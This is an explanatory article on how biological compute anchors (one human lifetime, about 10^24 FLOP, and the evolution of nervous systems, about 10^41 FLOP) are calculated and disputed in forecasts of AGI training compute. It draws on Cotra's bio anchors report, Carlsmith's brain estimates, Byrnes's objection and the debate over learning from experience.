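# Human-lifetime and evolution compute estimates for AGI that learns from experience

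## What is a compute anchor, and what is the dispute about learning from experience?

A compute anchor is a quantity from biology used as a first guess at how much computation it would take to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Human brains are the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, so a count of the operations in the process that produced them gives forecasters a starting point. That process could be one person's growth from birth to adulthood, which took about 10^24 operations, or the whole evolution of nervous systems, which took about 10^41.

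Companies already use more compute to train a single AI model than the human-lifetime estimate. The evolution estimate is about 14 orders of magnitude larger than the largest training run on record. It therefore matters a lot which of the two, if either, is the right comparison. That depends partly on whether one thinks a machine will become intelligent by absorbing what people have written or by acting in the world and learning from what happens.

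### Counting computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, excluding the compute used to run it afterwards. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

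Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the forecast described below. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take a little over three years to do that much computation. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training compute has since grown roughly fivefold a year and that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or some 5,000 times as much as GPT-3. Leading models can use less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP.

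### The 2020 report

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to turn biological counts into a forecast. It forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. TAI is not quite the same as AGI, since a system could transform the economy and still lack some abilities that every adult has. The difference is mostly small for estimating training compute, because Cotra had in mind a single model able to do very demanding work, such as the hardest parts of science and engineering.

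The report first estimates how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, then estimates the year in which somebody could afford it. Fixing the algorithms at 2020 keeps guesses about future research out of the first estimate. They enter only in the second, along with the falling price of computation and companies' growing willingness to spend. The report's central date, around 2050, now looks too late, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. The two-part structure has held up better, and the report uses biology in the first part, to estimate the compute required.

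Cotra gave six answers to it. Two of them count operations directly: the lifetime hypothesis and the evolution hypothesis. The other four begin with the brain's speed, which she put at about 10^15 FLOP/s. They suppose a model that performs ten times as many operations for each subjective second, a subjective second being the amount of experience a person would have in one second, however fast the machine runs. For a language model that is about three or four words of text. The remaining problem is how much experience the model needs, and for this Cotra used a formula:

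Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters, the values in the network that training adjusts. The model needs K × P^α separate pieces of feedback, with α around 0.8, so bigger networks need more data, but not quite in proportion to their size. H is the effective horizon length of a task, which is how much subjective experience it takes to get enough feedback to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It may be about a second for guessing the next word, but could be months or years for learning a profession.

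One of Cotra's examples, a model that can master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can, shows how strongly training cost depends on H. Mastering a game takes a person hours, so Cotra sets H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. The model is bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with F at 10^11 and P at 3 × 10^9. With K at 1,700, it needs about 65 billion pieces of feedback, and training takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at the prices Cotra used. If the same model could get useful feedback every second, training would cost under $60,000.

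Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky noted in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 summary for lay readers, that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious. The case for short horizons is that long tasks often break into short ones. A model that has practiced adding a good next sentence to an essay a million times may be able to write whole essays without practicing those a million times. People can also reward a promising step without waiting for the outcome. The case for long horizons is that some abilities become apparent only slowly. If evolution spent hundreds of millions of generations selecting animals that learn well, it may take months or years of experience to find out which of two similar models is the better learner.

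The three "network" rows in the table below differ only in this respect. All three assume a network with about as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

| Hypothesis | What the estimate rests on | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to about age 32, adjusted upward | 10^27 (10^28 after a further adjustment) | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes of subjective experience | 10^31 | 20% |
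| Genome | Only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (7.5 × 10^8), with feedback after 1 to 32 subjective years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback after 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since they first evolved | 10^41 | 10% |
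| More than all of these | No estimate | None | 10% |

The table's lifetime row has 10^27 FLOP, although the biological count is 10^24. Cotra raised the count by three orders of magnitude, reasoning that human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones and that the models of 2020 already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The further increase to 10^28 comes from an argument about markets. By 2020 DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and any large company could have paid for much more. If so little compute were enough for transformative AI, somebody would probably have built it already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27.

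The weights are Cotra's judgement of how likely each hypothesis is to describe the true minimum, and she acknowledged that they rest on intuitions that differ from person to person. She thought it 80% likely that the compute for the long-horizon network, or less, would be enough, and 90% likely that the compute for the evolution hypothesis, or less, would be. For the last 10%, she assumed no transformative AI this century. The lifetime and evolution hypotheses, at the two ends of the range, have a combined weight of only 15%. Most of her forecast comes from the middle rows of the table, where a large network learns much as networks did in 2020.

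### Imitation and experience

The dispute is about whether machines will go on learning in that way. Leading language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-made text and other data. This is a form of imitation learning, or learning to reproduce what people wrote or did. The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, gets a reward for good results and adjusts. The reward may come from a person's rating or from a check on the result, such as whether code runs.

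The recipe produces good results but has low sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves for each unit of data or experience. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra equated to about 3,000 years of reading at human speed, and it was still less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language.

David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think the recipe relies on the wrong source of data. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, their chapter for an MIT Press book, argues that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model has already gone into training or soon will. Crouse (2025) covered the chapter that April in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* Silver and Sutton add that even an endless supply of human data would not include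 a theorem that nobody has proved. They think a learner needs a source of data that improves as it does, and the only one they see is the learner's own actions and their consequences.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by testing its attempts with a proof checker.

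Silver and Sutton extend the idea beyond mathematics. They want an agent to have one long stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next. The agent's rewards should come from the effects of its actions. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted is supplying evidence about the recipe, while an expert who rates the recipe on paper is prejudging it. They argue that an agent trained only on prejudgements can never find a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Similarly, they say, a machine that had learned to reason from people of a thousand years ago would explain the physical world in theistic terms, and only contact with that world could correct it.

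They would still use some human data, because people are part of an agent's environment and a small amount of human feedback can steer a large amount of independent learning. They think RL fell out of favour because programs such as AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go only inside simulations with exact rules and a clear score, and language models then offered a breadth that no game-playing program had. They hope to combine that breadth with RL's ability to discover new strategies.

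Both men have since founded companies based on this view. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to build superintelligence with the methods that worked in games. Kahn (2026) reported its valuation as $5 billion in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab. He said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

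The opposing view is that pretraining followed by RL already works and keeps improving with scale. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for it in an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. His hypothesis, which dates from 2017, is that clever new methods matter little compared with a few ingredients, chiefly compute, plenty of varied data and an objective that can keep being scaled up. He said that pretraining still brings gains and that RL now shows the same steady returns across a wide variety of tasks. Patel raised a version of Sutton's objection, that something with the core of human learning would not need specially built practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Amodei answered that those environments are meant to provide breadth. He said language models generalised poorly when they were trained on narrow collections of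 text and began to generalise well once they were trained on a wide sweep of the internet, and he expects RL to follow the same pattern.

Amodei conceded that models, unlike people, need trillions of words to learn. He called this gap in sample efficiency a genuine puzzle, but said it probably does not matter because a trained model adapts well to whatever it is given within a single long session.

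The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both rely on RL, and AlphaProof, the strongest example of learning from experience, started from human proofs. Silver and Sutton's definition of RL even includes adaptation within a session, provided that it responds to feedback from the environment. The evidence so far favors the conventional recipe. Astral Codex Ten observes that the scaling trends have mostly held and that no new paradigm had displaced them by 2026. It is still unclear whether the recipe can produce a machine that keeps learning for years, as efficiently as a person does, in settings its training never covered.

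Silver and Sutton don't estimate how much compute it would take to train an AGI that learns mainly from its own actions. The two anchors provide estimates, which depend on where the learning algorithm comes from. The lifetime anchor assumes that researchers can write an algorithm about as good as the one a newborn's brain runs, so compute is needed only for the equivalent of a human upbringing. The evolution anchor assumes that researchers can't write such an algorithm and have to search for it, and that the search is no more efficient than natural selection starting from a nerve net of a few dozen cells.

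Cotra doubted that people would design such an algorithm by hand, since the standard training method had been in use for decades without a dramatic gain in sample efficiency. She expected a search to find the learner, using much less compute than evolution did. Sutton is working on the opposite assumption, that people can design it. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the goal as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Such a machine would fit the top row of Cotra's table, which she gave 5%.

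## How is the human-lifetime anchor calculated?

The calculation multiplies a speed by a length of time. Cotra assumed that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The number of years hardly affects the answer. Counting only the first 16 would halve the total, which is a small change for an estimate measured in orders of magnitude. The brain's computing speed is much less certain, and so is the factor of about 1,000 by which Cotra then multiplied the total to estimate how much compute a machine would need.

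### Where the brain's 10^15 comes from

The speed comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020), a report written at Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a brain can do.

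In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel. That many would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of the signals between neurons. A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that travels to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he estimated that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Spikes therefore arrive at synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times per second. Calculating the effect of each arrival on the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP in a simple model. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more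 complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also budgeted between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for working out when it fires, which adds a similar amount.

The lifetime anchor is meant to cover a brain that is learning, and Carlsmith considered learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. In the simplest models, a synapse gets stronger or weaker depending on the activity on either side of it, and each change takes perhaps three to five FLOP. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, takes about twice as much compute as running the same network without learning. Carlsmith also noted that more than half of the energy used by the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, goes to ordinary signaling, which very roughly suggests that learning takes no more compute than signaling. His best guess was that 100 FLOP per arriving spike leaves enough room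 for learning. He expected the brain's other chemical signals to add little, mostly because they are slower or less precisely targeted.

He checked the result in other ways, and they scatter widely:

- **Vision.** An image classifier that handles ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognize, runs on 10^10 FLOP/s. If human-level classification takes 100 times as much and uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, the whole brain comes out at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith called these inputs "very made-up".
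- **The retina.** Neural networks that predict the retina's output scale up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for a whole brain, though they may use far more computation than the retina's job requires.
- **Communication.** If brains had the same ratio of communication to calculation as supercomputers, they would run at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
- **Energy limits.** Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A conventional computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The limit doesn't strictly apply to brains, because a brain need not do anything resembling a FLOP.

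Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He also gave probabilities for the narrower question of how many FLOP/s it takes to run a model with a working part for every neuron and synapse. Multiplying his ranges by a billion seconds gives the lifetime totals in FLOP.

| FLOP/s needed | Carlsmith's probability | Lifetime total |
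|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | Below 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | Above 10^30 FLOP |

The usual estimate of 10^24 FLOP is therefore near the middle of a very wide distribution. Carlsmith found the arguments for going below his main range more persuasive than those for going above it. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so matching the brain's abilities may not require modeling every neuron.

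### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the estimates in the literature at 10^15 to 10^17 and uses 10^16 as a convenient unit because no estimate is canonical.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher estimate for the brain, between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and 6 × 10^18 by another method. Most of the difference from Carlsmith comes from the assumed firing rate. The first range allows 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing and assumes that each neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, as fast as its recovery time permits, though real neurons are silent most of the time. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, so the paper is weak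 evidence for a higher lifetime total.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) has the widest range, citing a 2008 estimate of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, and calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". However, an emulation has to reproduce how a brain works, and nobody knows how much biological detail that takes. A machine that only has to do the same tasks as a brain can leave out any detail that doesn't affect them.

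Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated a brain at full human scale, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a Chinese supercomputer that sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That figure is the speed of the machine. A simulation can run slower or faster than the brain it models, so calculating the compute needed for one second of brain activity also requires knowing how much brain time the computer simulated per second. The model's synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues thought the biological evidence was too thin to set the parameters for learning across a whole brain. The simulation therefore can't reproduce the learning that happens over a human lifetime.

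### Why Cotra multiplied by about 1,000

One of Cotra's reasons was how much data the systems of 2020 needed. AlphaStar, for example, had played for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes.

A larger model also increases training compute in two ways. If a model does ten times as many operations per subjective second as a brain, it would normally have about ten times as many parameters too. By Cotra's formula, training it takes about 10 × 10^0.8, or 63 times, as much compute. She rounded this to two orders of magnitude.

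A comparison of technology with nature also led Cotra to expect a larger penalty for training a model than for running one. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, had found that human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought a brain's FLOP/s was more like a running cost, and its lifetime total FLOP more like a manufacturing cost.

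Finally, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, the structure of language and the way objects move. Researchers might use extra compute working out how to build the same expectations into a model, or the model might use extra compute learning them.

Multiplying these reasons together doesn't give 1,000, and they overlap, since models need so much data partly because they are large. Cotra said she chose the figure "somewhat arbitrarily". Her distribution around it is very wide, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail toward higher values. If the lifetime is the right anchor, she thought there was about an even chance that 1,000 times the brain's total, or 10^27 FLOP, would be enough.

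Cotra doubted that the human lifetime was the right anchor, partly because some company would probably have built such a machine already if it were. She saw two ways the hypothesis could be true, and found it more plausible that a small model would be enough and would get feedback quickly. This model would run on 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, have about as many parameters, and need only one to ten seconds of experience for each useful piece of feedback. Her formula then gives between about 10^23 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which is close to the human-lifetime estimate. But the model would have to do the brain's work with a thousandth or less of the brain's computation. Cotra saw no reason to expect human designs to beat natural selection by so much, and she thought the most important abilities probably need longer feedback.

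The alternative was a large model that learns from far less data than the trends predict. Suppose it has 10^15 parameters and uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Even with feedback every second, the formula gives about 2 × 10^31 FLOP for training. To train it with 10^27 FLOP, researchers would have to cut the data it needs by a factor of more than 10,000, and the forecast requires them to do so within two to five years of trying. Cotra knew of no plausible way to do that.

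### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks that the multiplier should be less than one. His argument, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021), starts from four assumptions:

- Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", which is a learning algorithm, together with the method by which the brain uses what it learns.
- This algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and not just a network with an unusual layout.
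- People are able to understand the algorithm, though nobody does yet.
- Researchers will eventually work it out and build transformative AI with it, and no other approach will get there first.

Byrnes's claim is about what would follow if these assumptions were true. He said he did not exactly believe them, and he presented no evidence for them. Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected them.

If they were, we could learn little from the record of existing models. A machine that ran the brain's learning algorithm should need about as much data as a brain, and the relationship between a network's size and the data it needs might not apply to it. Cotra's distinction between running costs and manufacturing costs would also disappear. If a machine and a brain learn equally well from the same experience, the machine's total cost exceeds the brain's only to the extent that each second of learning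 costs more. Christiano's two comparisons would then be alternative estimates of the same ratio.

Byrnes rejected both penalties, arguing that Carlsmith had already included the inefficiency of machines. Carlsmith started with neurons and synapses and worked out how many computer operations it would take to do their job, so adding a penalty because computers are less efficient than brains counts that inefficiency twice.

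Byrnes illustrated this objection with electricity use. He guessed that computers manage about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, so simulating a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the roughly 20 watts a real brain uses. Nobody would then multiply by another 1,000, on the grounds that human inventions are generally less efficient than natural ones, and conclude that the computer needs 200 megawatts. Byrnes later added that his figure for computers might be wrong, and it does look too pessimistic. Carlsmith listed a 2017-era chip, the V100, at 10^14 FLOP/s on 300 watts, which would bring the simulated brain down to about 3 kilowatts, but the objection is the same with either number.

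Byrnes then argued that a factor of one is still too high, because it reflects the compute needed to simulate neurons, and someone who understood the algorithm could program it directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take vastly longer to get the answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. His example from the brain is a circuit of about 30 neurons that passes a wave of activity around in an endless loop. A simulation would have to track every neuron and connection, but a programmer who knew what the circuit was for could replace it with one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ).

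Computer chips are also about ten million times faster than neurons, so they can use methods with many steps in a row that a brain has no time for. Byrnes expected early versions of a brain-like program to be inefficient, but he expected the factor to drop well below one after a few years of improvement. He also thought 30 years of experience was too long, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, though using a shorter period would change the total by less than a factor of ten.

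### When the objection holds

The objection depends heavily on the second and third assumptions, that the brain's algorithm is unlike deep learning and that people can understand it.

If the brain learns in much the same way as artificial networks do, there may be no undiscovered algorithm to find, and the data requirements of existing networks are a fair guide to what a machine would need. Neuroscientists disagree about whether it does, but at least one whom Carlsmith consulted, Blake Richards, favored the view that the brain's learning compute grows with size in much the same way as the compute required by backpropagation, the procedure behind gradient descent. A multiplier above one would not be double counting. Carlsmith's figure includes the compute needed to do a neuron's work on a chip, but it assumes the right software, so it doesn't include the extra compute that a worse way of learning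 would need.

If the brain's algorithm is different but nobody can understand it, engineers would have to copy the neurons, and the factor would be about one. They would also need to know how a newborn's brain is wired and how its synapses change with experience. Feng and colleagues had to leave out how synapses change.

If people can understand the algorithm, Carlsmith's own analysis supports a lower compute estimate. Counting the low-level parts of a computer the way he counted neurons gives a figure far above the computer's actual FLOP/s. For instance, simulating every transistor in a V100 would take much more than the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip performs. The same kind of count probably also overstates the compute needed to match a brain, but nobody can say by how much, and Byrnes gave no number. He also did not address the useful expectations that babies may be born with. If a newborn's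 brain contains a lot of evolved structure, researchers would have to supply that too, as a starting point for the learning algorithm.

The objection is strongest, then, against raising a figure already expressed in FLOP simply because brains are efficient. Forecasters still do this. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s as a guide to the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks, and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude for that reason.

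### How far the answer moves

The table below combines three estimates of the brain's speed with three multipliers. A multiplier of 0.1 represents a modest version of Byrnes's view, 1 represents the compute needed to simulate neurons, and 1,000 is Cotra's median.

| Brain speed | Factor 0.1 | Factor 1 | Factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
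| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |

The totals run from 10^21 to 10^29 FLOP, and the two uncertainties contribute four orders of magnitude each. Even if neuroscience established that the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, the total could still be anywhere from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, depending on which learning algorithm the machine uses.

Seven of the nine totals are smaller than the largest known training run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The other two use Cotra's factor of 1,000.

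The speed and the multiplier may not be independent, either. If the brain's speed is as high as 10^17, that is probably because individual neurons do complicated things that take a lot of compute to simulate. A programmer who understood a circuit's purpose, as with the 30 neurons and the sine function, might save the most compute in those cases. On Byrnes's assumptions, a high estimate of the brain's speed could therefore go with a lower multiplier, and the training compute would rise by less than it does in the table.

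## How is the evolution anchor calculated, and is it an upper limit?

The evolution anchor multiplies a speed by a length of time, as the lifetime anchor does, but the speed is that of every animal alive at once. Cotra estimated that about 10^21 small animals were alive at any given time, each doing about 10^4 FLOP/s, over the 10^16 seconds since neurons first appeared:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

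Astral Codex Ten later gave the figure as 10^45, but Cotra's report has 10^41.

People often treat this total as an upper limit on the compute AGI needs, reasoning that engineers working deliberately should need no more computation than blind selection used to produce human intelligence. The argument holds only if brains are the main thing a rerun of evolution would have to compute, and if evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky.

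### Why worms stand for the average animal

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

Cotra based the number of animals on nematodes, a group of tiny worms with 10^20 to 10^22 members alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. Together, the worms perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform nearly as much, about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

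However, there have been billions of humans for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the human population before farming at under ten million. By Cotra's estimate of a human brain's speed, their brains together performed at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. The number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same throughout evolution, so Cotra took the nematode as the "average ancestor".

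That phrase is misleading, because the count covers all animals and almost none of these worms were our ancestors. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that a total consisting mostly of nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved. The total is a poor description of the path that led to humans, but somebody rerunning the search would not know in advance which lineage would succeed. They would also have to spend compute on some that failed, though how many is an open question.

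Insects may account for more computation than nematodes. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insects at 10^19, and the simplest neuron models they list take about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. If a typical insect has 3,000 neurons, insects perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s in total, three times as much as the nematodes. If it has 100,000, like a fruit fly, the total is 10^27 FLOP/s, and the evolution anchor rises by two orders of magnitude. Cotra said that she had not investigated her inputs very thoroughly.

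More detailed models of a neuron raise the total much further. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, which comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP in all. (The inputs they list actually give about 10^34 FLOP/s at the low end, or 3 × 10^41 FLOP in all.)

### Why a machine might need less

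Cotra pointed out that animal population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can support, and were probably far larger than an efficient search for intelligence would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can die in a flood. An artificial environment could test the ability researchers want much more directly.

Shulman and Bostrom added several other kinds of waste:

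- Much of selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites.
- A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it.
- In a deadly environment, few animals live long enough to benefit from learning.
- The same lethal mutations keep coming back, generation after generation.

An engineer could avoid most of this. They thought the compute savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but found no good basis for choosing between those numbers.

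Existing machines provide some evidence that the savings are large. Together, the animals in Cotra's estimate would perform the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar in a hundredth of a second. The largest known training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to 50 seconds of evolution. Cotra argued that if training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. But machines had already made substantial progress on object recognition and the control of movement, which animals were under strong pressure to do well.

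This is good evidence that engineers can beat evolution at producing particular skills, but weaker evidence about the ability to learn new skills from little data, which the evolution anchor is mainly meant to cover. Language models also start from human text, which may replace part of the search. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who discussed the anchor in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, did not think that progress over a decade in which training compute grew by six or seven orders of magnitude was strong evidence against a requirement of around 10^40 FLOP.

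### The cost of a world to live in

Cotra's total covers only nervous systems. But neurons respond to what happens around an animal, so a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate bodies and an environment. Nuño Sempere raised this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, and suggested the video game Minecraft and a simulation of Earth's atmosphere as possible reference points for the environment.

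Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* estimates how much compute Minecraft and an atmospheric simulation would each add to the evolution anchor. Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so running it for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The atmospheric simulation ran on a machine capable of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which gives 4 × 10^29 FLOP over the same period. Both are negligible next to the anchor's 10^41 FLOP.

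These figures are too low for a literal rerun of evolution, because a single copy of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 animals. Suppose instead that the simulation uses 10^25 FLOP/s for the world, as much as for the brains in it. Spread over Earth's surface, that is about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for each 10-by-10-meter plot, four times what Minecraft needs. This may well be enough, and it would only double the anchor. But it is just 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. If every worm needed its own world as detailed as Minecraft, the total would be about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

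The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes the most extreme version, which simulates life at the level of molecules. Ahuja and Schmidt took a figure of 10^60 FLOP from the post. The calculation starts with 10^10 people of 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that one FLOP per atom per second was far too low and that the factor of a million was arbitrary. They also doubted that every atom in a human body had mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

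Nobody would build such a simulation if a simpler environment worked as well. Shulman and Bostrom thought an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature. Cotra expected the model to use more compute than its environment, partly because programs that play video games were already using about as much compute as the games themselves.

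Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, then gave up. They noticed that any answer would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which is to start from what evolution actually used rather than a guess about what would have been enough.

The anchor may also omit relevant computation from before neurons evolved. Cotra mentioned the cells that neurons evolved from, and said that simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more compute than simulating their few neurons. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar microbes alive today. Counting each of them as one FLOP/s would make the total about 500,000 times larger. That larger total may not be meaningful, since engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, but the estimate clearly depends heavily on the decision to count only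 neurons.

### Was evolution on Earth lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom raised a problem that counting animals more accurately would not solve. Suppose human-level intelligence is so hard to evolve that it arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The intelligent inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if it succeeded almost everywhere, because nobody exists to observe the failures. This is called an observation selection effect. If Earth was such a rare success, rerunning its history once would probably not produce intelligence, and 10^41 FLOP would be far too little.

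How much we can infer from our own existence depends on how we should reason from it, which is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. If it lands heads, ten people are created in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everybody is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, and the two effects cancel out.

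The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. In the example above, it favors easy evolution by a factor of up to 10^1000, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. But the same reasoning implies that anyone who gives some probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom accepted that many people would find such conclusions objectionable, so they also worked out what follows without the assumption.

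Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is not evidence of how hard it was to evolve. We can still learn about the difficulty from other facts about Earth's history, as long as observers were not guaranteed to see them.

Considerable intelligence evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Its descendants include octopuses, crows and elephants, which all evolved complex learning and tool use separately from us. The steps from a primitive nervous system to a brain like theirs therefore can't have been extraordinarily difficult. However, these animals all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the evolution of neurons could have been a stroke of luck, as could the final step from animals like these to humans.

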